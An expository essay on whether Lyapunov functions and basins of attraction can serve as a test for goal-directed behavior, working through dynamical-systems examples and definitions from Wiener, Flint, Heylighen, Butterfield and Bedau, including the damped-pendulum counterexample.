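# Detecting goal-directed behavior through Lyapunov functions and basins of attraction

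## State spaces, basins of attraction and Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system moves, until the system settles. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892, in a thesis on the stability of motion. Engineers began using them during the Cold War for aerospace guidance systems, whose equations other methods could not handle.

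Lyapunov functions also suggest a test for goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that tends toward one outcome from many starting points and returns to that course after interference. A thermostat, for example, brings a cold room and an overheated one to the same temperature. If a number calculated from the room's state falls wherever the room starts, and falls again after someone briefly opens a window, then the state where that number is lowest looks like a candidate for the thermostat's goal. The test uses only the system's motion and requires no guesses about beliefs or plans. It is less clear whether the test works.

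### States, trajectories and basins

The state space of a system is the set of all states it can be in. For a room it might be a line of temperatures. For a pendulum it is a surface, because describing the state takes two numbers, an angle and a speed. A differential equation gives the velocity of the state at each point, and a trajectory is the curve of states the system passes through from a given start. Krishnaswami (2020), in *Notes on Nonlinear Dynamics*, suggests picturing a fluid in steady flow, with the state as a test particle that the fluid carries along.

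One small system has nearly all the structure that matters here. Its state is a single number x, and its equation is

dx/dt = x − x³

Stephen Wiggins sets the equation dx/dt = x − x³ as an exercise in an online differential-equations textbook on LibreTexts. The velocity, x − x³, is zero at −1, 0 and 1. These are the equilibria, states that the system does not leave if undisturbed. The velocity is positive between 0 and 1, so x rises there, and negative above 1, so x falls. So x moves toward 1 from any positive starting value and, by symmetry, toward −1 from any negative one. A state exactly at 0 stays there, like a marble balanced on an upturned bowl, but any state beside it moves away.

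An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and stay close to. Its basin of attraction consists of all starting states whose trajectories approach it. Here the attractors are 1 and −1, their basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and 0, an unstable equilibrium, is the boundary. On a line, an unstable equilibrium must lie between any two neighboring stable ones, as *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) points out. The velocity must change from leftward to rightward between them, and a continuous velocity must pass through zero to do so.

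This equation happens to have an exact solution. From a positive start x₀,

x(t) = 1 / √(1 + (1/x₀² − 1)e^(−2t))

The exponential term decays to zero, so x tends to 1 for any x₀. Motion near the boundary is slow, so the system takes longer to approach 1 when it starts closer to the boundary. It reaches 0.9 in about 1.3 units of time from x₀ = 0.5, about 3.0 from 0.1, and about 5.3 from 0.01.

Knowing the equilibria is not enough to predict any of this. Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), work through the same equation with its sign reversed, dx/dt = −x + x³. The equilibria are again −1, 0 and 1, but now 0 attracts every state between −1 and 1, and states farther out diverge to infinity.

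### Staying near and converging

The definition of an attractor has two requirements, and a system can meet either one without the other.

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. More exactly, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start near enough converge to it. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (Basar, Meyn and Perkins, 2010) illustrates the difference with a frictionless pendulum. Hanging straight down is a stable equilibrium, since a small nudge produces a small swing that never grows. The swing also never dies out, so the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable.

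Every trajectory can converge to a point without that point being stable. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) describes a point that hops around a circle, each hop taking it from angle θ to θ + 1 − cos θ. The hop has length zero at θ = 0 and goes forward everywhere else, so the point converges to 0 from any start. But if it starts slightly past 0, it has to travel the whole way round the circle first. Milnor uses the example to support a definition of "attractor" that doesn't require stability, at a time when mathematicians had not agreed on a definition. For a test of goals, the requirement that trajectories starting near the target stay near it seems worth keeping, because a system that crosses its entire state space after a slight nudge is a poor model of something that holds to a target.

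### Lyapunov's direct theorem

Most equations of motion have no usable exact solution. Lyapunov's direct theorem gets around this, and Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, identifies that as its strength: it establishes stability without solving the equation. Take an equilibrium x* and an open region D around it. Suppose someone can produce a function V on D, with continuous derivatives, such that

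- V is zero at x*;
- V is positive everywhere else in D;
- dV/dt, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, is negative everywhere in D except at x*.

Then x* is asymptotically stable. If we only require that dV/dt is never positive, the theorem still guarantees stability but not convergence. By the chain rule, dV/dt is the slope of V times the velocity of the state (in several dimensions, the gradient of V dotted with the velocity). Both are known at every point, so we can compute dV/dt without knowing the trajectory.

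Basar and colleagues give a short proof that a falling V forces the state to converge. The proof has to rule out the possibility that V keeps falling but levels off above zero. V can be pictured as the height of a bowl. The proof picks a level low enough that the part of the bowl below it is bounded and lies well inside D. A trajectory that starts below that level cannot leave, because V would have to rise. Since V falls and cannot go below zero, it must approach some limit v₀.

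Suppose v₀ were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the shell of states where V lies between v₀ and its starting value. The shell excludes the equilibrium, so dV/dt is negative throughout it. Because dV/dt is continuous and the shell is closed and bounded, there is some ε > 0 such that dV/dt is at most −ε everywhere in the shell. V would therefore fall by at least ε in every unit of time and drop below zero, which is impossible. Hence v₀ is zero, and the equilibrium is the only state in the bowl where V is zero.

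For a global claim, one that covers every possible starting state, the theorem also requires that V grow without limit as the state goes to infinity. Otherwise, as Tedrake warns, a trajectory might run off to infinity while V keeps decreasing.

A function V that decreases along trajectories is almost no evidence of goal-directed behavior unless V is also lowest at the equilibrium. Krishnaswami shows that every flow on a line has a potential φ, a function whose slope is minus the velocity, and that φ never increases along the flow. For example, if dx/dt = 1, the state drifts to the right forever and φ = −x keeps decreasing, but there is no equilibrium for the state to approach.

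### Two wells and a push

For dx/dt = x − x³, Krishnaswami's recipe gives

V(x) = (x² − 1)²/4

Its slope is x³ − x, exactly minus the velocity, so

dV/dt = (x³ − x)(x − x³) = −(x³ − x)²

This is negative everywhere except at the three equilibria. The graph of V has two wells that reach zero at −1 and 1, with a hump of height 1/4 between them at 0. V does not meet the conditions of the theorem over the whole line, because it is zero at two points. It does meet them over the positive numbers, with x* = 1, and over the negative numbers, with x* = −1.

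| State x | Velocity dx/dt | V(x) | Where the trajectory ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.875 | 0.391 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.245 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.099 | 0.245 | −1 |

A perturbation is a single push that moves the system to another state without changing its dynamics. (A persistent disturbance, a force or error that keeps acting while the system runs, is a harder case.) Suppose the system starts at 0.5, heading toward 1, and a perturbation moves it to 0.1. V jumps from 0.141 to 0.245, then immediately starts falling again. After about 1.7 units of time, the system is back at 0.5 and continues toward 1.

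A slightly larger push takes it to −0.1. V again jumps to 0.245 and falls at the same rate as before, but now the system goes to −1. Someone who watched only V could not tell the two cases apart, because V measures height above the floor of a well and both floors are at the same height.

An estimate based on V can also understate the size of a basin. Engineers often use the set of states where V lies below some level as a guaranteed part of the basin, a method that Tedrake sets out in detail. On the positive side, the condition V < 1/4 picks out the states between 0 and √2, about 1.41. At a starting point of 1.5, V is above the height of the hump, so V alone does not rule out a crossing to the other well, but the sign of the velocity shows that the system never crosses.

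The function W(x) = (ln x)²/2, defined for positive x, certifies the whole basin of 1, whereas V certifies only part of it. Along trajectories, dW/dt = (ln x)(1 − x²), which is negative for every positive x other than 1. W also grows without limit as x approaches 0 or infinity, which is the condition Kellett gives for certifying an entire open region.

Basins get more complicated once the state has more than one component. If the system has inertia, it behaves like a heavy ball rolling with friction over the same two wells. Its state is now a position x and a velocity y, with dy/dt = x − x³ − δy, where δ is the strength of the friction. LibreTexts' *Lyapunov's Method and the LaSalle Invariance Principle* uses the ball's energy as the Lyapunov function, which is V(x) + y²/2 up to a constant. The energy changes at the rate −δy². This rate is zero whenever the ball is momentarily at rest, even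 halfway up a slope, so it is not strictly negative everywhere away from the equilibria. By LaSalle's invariance principle, trajectories must still approach the states where the system can remain with constant energy, which here are only the three equilibria.

*Asymptotic behavior for a class of damped second-order gradient systems* (2025) includes two simulations of such a system, started at rest at +0.01 and −0.01, which end in opposite wells. The boundary between the basins is now a curve through the origin in the plane of positions and velocities, and position alone no longer determines the outcome. A ball at 0.5 moving left fast enough can go over the hump and end at −1.

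### The proposal and what it has to answer

The proposal under test is that a system is directed at a set of states if some function decreases reliably along its trajectories toward that set from a broad region. "Reliably" means that the decrease resumes after perturbations and continues under at least modest persistent disturbances. "Broad" rules out systems that reach the set only from a few carefully chosen starting states. The proposal gives no numerical threshold for either term. In the two-well example, the point 1 meets these conditions if half the line counts as broad and the pushes are small enough. Several authors have defined goals as attractors in roughly this way.

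Control engineering gives one reason to take the idea seriously. A controller that minimizes total future cost has a "cost-to-go", the lowest total cost achievable from the present state onward. Tedrake notes that the cost-to-go falls along the controlled trajectory at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function as long as costs are never negative. A system that pursues a goal optimally in this sense therefore has a decreasing function. The proposal is to infer a goal from a decreasing function, and this converse inference needs a separate argument.

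A system on a line always has a function that decreases along its trajectories, though that function may have no lowest point. In higher dimensions, converse theorems guarantee a Lyapunov function for asymptotically stable systems under fairly general conditions. These theorems support the proposal by showing that such functions are widely available, but they also imply that finding one shows nothing beyond stability.

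Detection depends on whether an observer can find the Lyapunov function. Wiggins writes in his LibreTexts textbook that there is no general method for finding one for an arbitrary differential equation. In physical systems, the energy is often nearly a Lyapunov function, but adapting it takes what Wiggins calls "mathematical artistry". Checking a candidate can also be hard, because dV/dt has to be negative at every state in the region and an observer can sample only some of them.

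A system may converge even if a candidate Lyapunov function fails to prove it. Basar and colleagues study a version of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear circuit model, with state (x₁, x₂) and an equilibrium at the origin. The obvious candidate, half the squared distance from the origin, proves only that trajectories stay near the origin. Adding the small term x₁x₂/6 to the candidate, with the dynamics unchanged, makes it strictly decrease along trajectories near the origin, which proves that they converge to it.

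The remaining question is whether the function identifies the goal. On the positive numbers, V and W both fall along every trajectory and reach their minimum at 1, but they can rank other states differently. V is lower at 0.1 than at 1.5 (0.245 against 0.391), while W is much higher at 0.1 (2.65 against 0.08). If we read a Lyapunov function as a measure of how well the system is doing, 1.5 is worse than 0.1 under V but better under W. The system's motion gives no reason to prefer one function to the other.

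## Definitions of a goal as an attractor

### Purpose as the correction of errors

The modern idea that a goal is a state to which a system keeps returning came partly from military engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as reducing the difference between the current state and a desired one.

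Wiener and Bigelow developed the thought with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The paper calls an action purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, which it defines as a final condition in which the acting object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though its designer had a purpose in mind, because its movement isn't directed at a final condition.

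"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. It describes this wording as vague and singles out a narrower class, behavior controlled by negative feedback. In this class, the object uses signals from the goal to reduce its current error, which is the difference between its present state and the goal. A snake's strike at a frog can fall outside the class because the strike is too fast to correct on the way.

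A system can correct its errors without having its goal as an attractor. Suppose a machine measures its error at regular intervals and moves back by c times that error, so that an error e becomes (1 − c)e. With c = 0.5 the errors run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the squared error falls at every step. With c = 2.5 they run 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, and the machine overshoots its goal by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in this way. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar disease who tries to drink a glass of water, but whose hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The patient has a goal, but holding the glass to the lips is not an attractor.

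In the 1943 paper, behavior must also be active to be purposeful, and it is active only if the object itself supplies the energy in its output. A thrown stone is passive, even if it reliably lands in the same place.

Over the following decades, biologists and philosophers, including Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1977), debated how to understand the apparent goal-directedness of living things. Okasha reviews this debate. Two behavioral signs of a goal became standard: plasticity, the ability to reach the goal from many starting points, and persistence, the tendency to head for the goal again after a deflection. A system can also count as goal-directed if it only gets ever closer to the goal or oscillates around it.

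Both signs concern what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. Tugby (2024) argues that attempts to reduce goal-directedness to simpler facts face much the same difficulties as attempts to reduce dispositions such as fragility, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is itself a disposition. A dynamical system at least gives claims about what it would do a common basis, because its equation of motion fixes what happens from every state, including states the system never visits. An observer who has seen only one trajectory knows very little about what would happen from other states.

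### A small target in a broad basin

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, asks for neither an energy source nor an error signal. An optimizing system, in his definition, tends to evolve toward a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and it keeps tending toward the same target despite perturbations. (A review posted beneath the essay calls the clause about perturbations redundant.)

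Flint's definition counts whatever brings about the goal as part of the system. One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber containing a building crew, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew replaces them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Scrambling the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough would destroy the crew and move the system out of its basin of attraction.

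Flint grades such systems in three ways:

- Robustness is the number of dimensions along which the system tolerates perturbations, and how large those perturbations can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone alters critical code in its computer.
- Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. The separation is clear for a robot moving a vase. In a growing tree there is nothing to separate.
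- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers would do this to the robot. No such change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley, and redirecting a tree's growth would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, though a weak one. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system more robust. The robot also adds weak points, since a cut wire could disable it and one flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint treats the two systems as points on a continuous scale.

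The tree qualifies as well. Its target set contains every configuration in which it has grown to full size, and its basin contains every configuration with a viable tree, including a seed in the ground. A tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk.

Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a counterexample to earlier definitions of optimization. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a small part of the space they could occupy, so those definitions counted it as an optimizer. Flint excludes it because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in, so the target set, water inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin.

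Flint also excludes a table of moving billiard balls, because nudging one ball changes where the balls come to rest, but this exclusion is harder to defend. He allows a tree to end in any of a huge number of full-grown shapes, and a ball in a valley to end in any of several hollows. If the target set is every arrangement in which all the billiard balls are at rest, the table meets the definition too. However the balls start, friction reduces their total kinetic energy until they stop, and a nudge only delays this. States of rest are also a vanishingly small fraction of all combinations of position and speed. Whether the table qualifies therefore depends on which target set the observer chooses, and the definition does not specify one.

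The essay is inconsistent about satellites. Flint first excludes a satellite in orbit, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Later, when he translates his terms into dynamical systems theory, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into and repeats. Only the exclusion is right, because nearby trajectories approach a stable limit cycle, whereas an ideal satellite stays in whatever orbit it is in, much as a frictionless pendulum keeps whatever swing it has. A satellite that fired its thrusters to correct its altitude could have a limit cycle.

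Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and the tree is his example of an optimizing system that is not an agent. The review beneath his essay identifies learning as what separates agents from other optimizing systems, in that an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. On both accounts, having an attractor is necessary but not sufficient for being a goal-directed agent.

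### The basin of a square-root program

Flint's most precise example is a short computer program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of an objective function. The objective is (x² − 2)², and the step size is 0.001. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so each pass through the loop replaces the current estimate x by

x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

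Flint writes that the initial estimate can be any number. He adds that someone could overwrite the estimate with a debugger while the program runs, and the estimate would still converge to the square root of 2. He takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent.

This is not correct. The objective has the same two-well shape as the earlier example function V, with minima at √2 (about 1.414) and −√2. Running the update from a few starting values gives the following.

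| Starting estimate | Next estimate | Where the program ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.414 |
| 0 | none (the slope is zero) | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.1008 | −1.414 |
| 18 | −5.184 | −1.414 |
| 21.5 | −18.08 | 1.414 |
| 23 | −25.48 | overflow error |

Small negative starts go to the wrong root, −√2, as expected from the two wells. The start at 18 also ends there, even though it lies on the positive side, where the slope points toward √2. The slope at 18 is so steep that a single step carries the estimate across both wells to −5.184. From 21.5 the estimate overshoots twice and ends at the correct root, √2. Between about 15.9 and 22.4 the two outcomes alternate in bands that get narrower toward the upper end.

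Beyond about 22.4 each step overshoots by more than the last, like the machine with c = 2.5, and the estimate grows until the computer can no longer represent the numbers. The limit follows from the update rule. With step size s, each step multiplies x by 1 − 4s(x² − 2), and the estimate diverges if this factor starts below −1, which happens when

x² > 2 + 1/(2s)

For a step size of s = 0.001, the limit is √502, or about 22.4. It is about 7.2 for s = 0.01 and about 70.7 for s = 0.0001. With infinitely small steps there would be no limit, and every positive start would converge to √2.

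The program is still an optimizing system. If its target set contains both roots, almost every start of size below 22.4 belongs to the basin, and the objective falls at every step until the program stops. But an observer could not work out the basin from the objective alone, because the same objective has different basins under different step sizes. As with V, the observer also could not tell from the falling objective which of the two minima the program will reach.

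### Attractors that need a supply of energy

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2023) restores something like the energy condition of 1943. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. "Equilibrium" here means thermodynamic equilibrium, a state in which no energy or matter flows through the system. A candle flame is far from equilibrium because it holds a steady shape only while wax and oxygen keep arriving.

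The traditional signs of a goal follow from the definition of an attractor. Every starting state in the basin leads to the same result (equifinality), and a broad basin also gives the system plasticity. A perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting state, from which it heads for the attractor again (persistence). Near an attractor on a line, a deviation to the right produces motion to the left, which amounts to negative feedback. This compensation stops at the edge of the basin, as with the larger push in the two-well example. Heylighen also counts concerted action, in which the parts of a system work together toward one result, among the features that an attractor explains.

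None of this depends on the phrase "far from equilibrium", which is there to exclude the ball in a bowl. In Heylighen's words, the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". *Goal-directedness*, an older encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system must act to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. Their standard example of a goal-directed system is a thermostat.

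An observer cannot distinguish a heated room returning to its set temperature from a bead settling in a bowl of syrup by their motion alone. Let u be how many degrees the room is above its set temperature. Suppose the heater offsets the heat loss at that setting, with a correction proportional to u, so that du/dt = −ku for some positive k. The bead obeys the same equation if the syrup is thick and u is its distance from the lowest point of the bowl. Both systems have the Lyapunov function u²/2, which falls at the rate ku². To tell them apart, an observer would have to measure the energy supply or cut it. Without power, the room drifts toward the outdoor temperature, while the bead settles as before.

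Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) criticize the energy condition in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They study self-maintaining patterns in a computer simulation that has no overt energy variable. The patterns recover their shape after many disturbances, but Heylighen's definition excludes them. They suggest grading systems by the geometry of their attractors and basins instead, which would put the ball in a bowl, the simulated patterns and living things on one scale, but they leave open whether such a measure can work.

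*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) uses entropy to argue that goal-directed behavior requires energy. When a football that could have been anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal, many possible states have become one, so the entropy of the ball's position has fallen. Because this reduction takes energy, the paper concludes that goal-directed behavior broadly requires metabolism, even in agents that are not alive.

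The same reasoning causes a problem for Flint's definition of an optimizing system as physically closed. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states of a closed system in classical mechanics keeps its volume as the system evolves, if each state includes the position and momentum of every atom, so a broad basin cannot shrink into a small target at that level of detail. The ball in the valley settles because friction turns its energy into heat, and the differences between its possible starting points remain in the motion of the atoms. The definition therefore needs either a coarser description, such as the position of the ball, or a system that can exchange energy with its surroundings. Flint suggests allowing an external power source, but his reason is that anything in a sealed box eventually runs down.

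Heylighen's group in Brussels is mainly interested in attractors that amount to survival. The web page for its research project, Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, describes simulations of random chemical reaction networks. When the networks are large and complex enough, some of the reactions form "organizations", closed sets that keep producing their own ingredients. The project treats every organization as directed at self-maintenance from the moment it exists, and treats resilience, the ability to remain an organization despite perturbations, as the observable sign of this. Counting every organization as goal-directed seems too broad. According to the page, a fragile organization may collapse at the slightest perturbation. Such an organization has almost no basin of attraction, so it would fail the attractor test in Heylighen's own definition.

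*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021), from the same group, is more selective. It requires that the system choose its direction, or at least appear to, unlike a leaf blown by the wind. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which draws on Heylighen, is stricter about where goals come from. It reserves the most basic kind of goal for organizations that compensate for perturbations to preserve themselves, and excludes machines whose targets came from a designer, such as thermostats, however well they work.

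### Entering a goal and staying there

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2012), the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield builds a toy model in which time moves in steps and each coarse state covers many microscopic arrangements. Every individual has a goal state, which can depend on its own history and that of its environment. The individual jumps to a random state at each step until it enters its goal. It then stays there forever, and the goal no longer changes. Butterfield sums up these formal conditions, which involve neither energy nor a gradual approach to the goal, as the idea that "a goal-state is an attractor".

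If there are ten states and each jump is equally likely to land on any of them, the chance that an individual is still outside its goal is about 12 percent after 20 steps and 0.5 percent after 50. The individual eventually reaches its goal, but nothing guides it there. Butterfield concedes that the model leaves out the main feature of feedback, the comparison of the present state with the goal, and does not deserve the name "control", though he adds that a richer version could include this comparison. A function equal to 1 outside the goal and 0 inside it never rises, but it stays flat until the individual arrives. So it is not a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, and an observer cannot use it to tell whether the individual is getting closer.

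Without the random search, the condition that a system never leaves its goal is weak. Water in a capped bottle satisfies it, and so does a system resting at the unstable equilibrium at 0 in the two-well example, which is not an attractor.

Heylighen's *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) uses almost the same condition, defining an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave. For systems subject to chance, he instead defines a region's attractiveness as the probability of entering it minus the probability of leaving it. A wide basin makes the region easy to enter, and a deep one makes it hard to leave. This graded definition is more realistic for living things, since they never stay in any state forever.

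Butterfield also distinguishes two ways in which a whole population can end up in a desired state. In "conforming", the dynamics take every state to the desired one. In "culling", each round replaces the individuals that are not in the desired state with newcomers in random states. After enough rounds, the two populations look the same. An observer who treats the population as the system finds an attractor in both cases, even though no individual moves toward the desired state under culling. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* makes the general point that whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on what the observer chooses to call the agent.

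### Which systems count

From left to right, the four criteria compared in the table come from Rosenblueth and colleagues, Flint, Heylighen and Butterfield. Where an author gave no verdict on a system, the entry shows the result of applying that author's criterion.

| System | Active and purposeful | Small target, broad basin | Attractor far from equilibrium | Never left once entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
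| Room with a thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in steady weather |
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes, weakly | No | Yes |
| Growing tree | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Only until it dies |
| Satellite without thrusters | No | No | No | Yes, for any orbit |
| Water in a capped bottle | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cerebellar patient lifting a glass | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the thermostat passes all four criteria. The ball in a valley passes some and fails others, and a damped pendulum, a common objection to definitions of this kind, gets the same results. The patient with the glass undoubtedly has a purpose, but no function decreases toward the intended state. Judged by the 1943 criterion, a test for attractors therefore wrongly classifies the ball as goal-directed and fails to detect the patient's purpose.

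## Why a pendulum passes the test

The standard counterexample to defining goals as attractors is the damped pendulum, a weight on a rod that friction slowly brings to rest. It ends up hanging straight down from nearly every starting state and returns there after a push, but almost nobody thinks that hanging straight down is its goal.

### The pendulum's energy

Let θ be the pendulum's angle from its lowest position and ω the rate at which the angle changes. In suitable units, the equations of motion are

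dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −sin θ − bω

where b is a positive number that measures friction. The energy is

E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ

The pendulum's energy is 0 when the weight (the bob) hangs still and 2 when the bob balances upright. It changes at the rate −bω², so it never rises. As with the ball rolling over two wells, the energy stops falling whenever the bob is momentarily still, so proving convergence again requires LaSalle's invariance principle.

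Nikolai Krasovskii and Joseph LaSalle published the principle independently, in 1959 and 1960. It implies that a trajectory that stays in a closed, bounded region approaches the states where the energy can remain constant. The pendulum's energy remains constant only if ω stays at zero, which requires −sin θ to be zero as well. This is true only straight down and straight up. A bob that turns around at 40 degrees starts moving again at once and loses more energy to friction.

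A pendulum that starts with energy below 2 cannot reach the upright position, so it must come to rest at the bottom. With more energy, it may go over the top several times first, but it still ends at the bottom unless it starts in one of the rare states that bring it to a halt exactly upright.

For b = 0.5, adding (ω sin θ)/4 to the energy also gives a strict Lyapunov function. The sum is zero when the bob hangs at rest and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every state except the two equilibria. For example, when the bob turns around at 90 degrees, the energy is momentarily constant but the sum is falling at a rate of 0.25. The pendulum therefore meets the full conditions of Lyapunov's theorem. Its basin contains almost the entire state space, so it recovers from almost any push that doesn't break the rod.

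### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding systems like this one the "equilibrium problem". He criticizes the approach of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel, which defines goals through plasticity and persistence. A woodpecker hunting for grubs and a marble in a bowl both have these features, but only the woodpecker has a goal. Bedau also lists the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum as a counterexample, but it isn't a counterexample to a Lyapunov test, because a push permanently changes the pendulum's swing.

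Nagel conceded that plasticity and persistence alone would make nearly every process goal-directed. He therefore also required the variables to be "orthogonal", or independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others. It isn't clear which variables he had in mind, so Bedau tries several versions of this requirement and some related proposals, numbered S1 to S6. A good condition should exclude the pendulum but keep a system such as the one that holds the water content of mammals' blood near 90 percent. In Nagel's simplified description, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it.

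S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau treats gravity as the only variable governing a simple pendulum, so S1 excludes simple pendulums. (Read literally, Nagel's wording may not exclude even those, because any angle can occur with any speed.) But a "rubber pendulum", which hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, satisfies S1. So does a "balloon pendulum", which hangs beneath a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens by about 0.3 percent over a climb of ten kilometers. Neither change seems to give a pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums satisfy S1 anyway, since their length, mass or air resistance varies slightly.

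The rubber pendulum is a counterexample only if its length changes slowly. Shortening the band as the bob passes through the bottom adds energy, much as a child does by pumping a swing. Well-timed changes could therefore make the bob swing wider, but ordinary changes in temperature are far too slow to do this.

S2 requires two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles pass, but the rubber and balloon pendulums fail because temperature and altitude don't push the bob back toward the bottom. Bedau responds with a "magnetic pendulum", a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull this bob back to the bottom, so it passes S2, even though adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal.

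Perhaps the restoring forces must also be coordinated, as S3 requires. Gravity and magnetism do not affect each other, so the magnetic pendulum fails this requirement. Unfortunately, the blood-water system fails it too, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood, not directly to each other.

S4 requires the forces that deflect a system to be independent of the forces that restore it. No persistent system could satisfy this, because restoring a system means matching the correction to the deflection. A gust changes the pendulum's angle, and the restoring force −sin θ depends on that angle. Likewise, drinking changes the water content of the blood, and the kidneys' output depends on that content.

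Nagel then revised the condition in response to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Under S5, deflecting and restoring forces must be independent apart from the balance the system itself brings about. Nagel's example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. No law of nature connects the two, so the connection must come from the machine's structure. Bedau points out that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back. The marble's return therefore also depends on the system's structure, so the marble satisfies S5.

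S6, which comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, says that the causal path from deflection to restoration must not be simple and direct. Guided missiles, woodpeckers and kidneys all pass. To get a pendulum past this condition, Bedau keeps adding parts:

- a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon and swings above an electromagnet;
- the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another pendulum;
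- a chamber without gravity encloses everything;
- a distant waterfall powers the electromagnet;
- the temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

(A balloon has no lift without gravity, so the apparatus would need a fixed mount.) The causal path is now long and indirect, but it is still hard to believe that the apparatus has a goal.

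Bedau infers that goal-directed systems differ from pendulums in kind, and that no amount of added complexity will turn a pendulum into a goal-directed system. The six failures support only the weaker conclusion that complexity is not enough, since it's always possible to add parts that contribute nothing to regulation. They leave open whether some arrangement of parts would succeed. A thermostat is also an arrangement of simple parts, none of which has a goal. Bedau relies on an argument in another of his papers for the general claim.

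### When a system malfunctions

Bedau objects to accepting that pendulums have goals, because the same reasoning would give malfunctioning systems the wrong goals. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads 3 degrees too low. The heater brings the room to 23 degrees and returns it there after every disturbance, and the squared distance from 23 degrees is a Lyapunov function. If goals are attractors, the thermostat's goal is 23 degrees, even though it was set to 20.

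Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a similar case from Douglas Ehring. A bird of prey systematically misses its target and generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. The bird's behavior is persistent with respect to wounding, though its goal is to kill.

Some theorists would accept these verdicts. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adopts the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that the purpose of a system is what the system does. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 remark that a weapon could turn out to be organized to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention. It isn't absurd to say that such a weapon is directed at its actual victims. Similarly, an engineer predicting the faulty thermostat's behavior would do better to use 23 degrees than 20.

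This seems wrong for the bird. We want to say that it is failing, which requires a standard that its actual behavior doesn't meet. A Lyapunov function doesn't provide that standard, because it is derived from the system's actual dynamics, including any faults.

### Being good for something

Bedau proposes that equilibrium systems are not goal-directed when their return to equilibrium benefits nothing. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but a pendulum can come to rest without benefiting anything.

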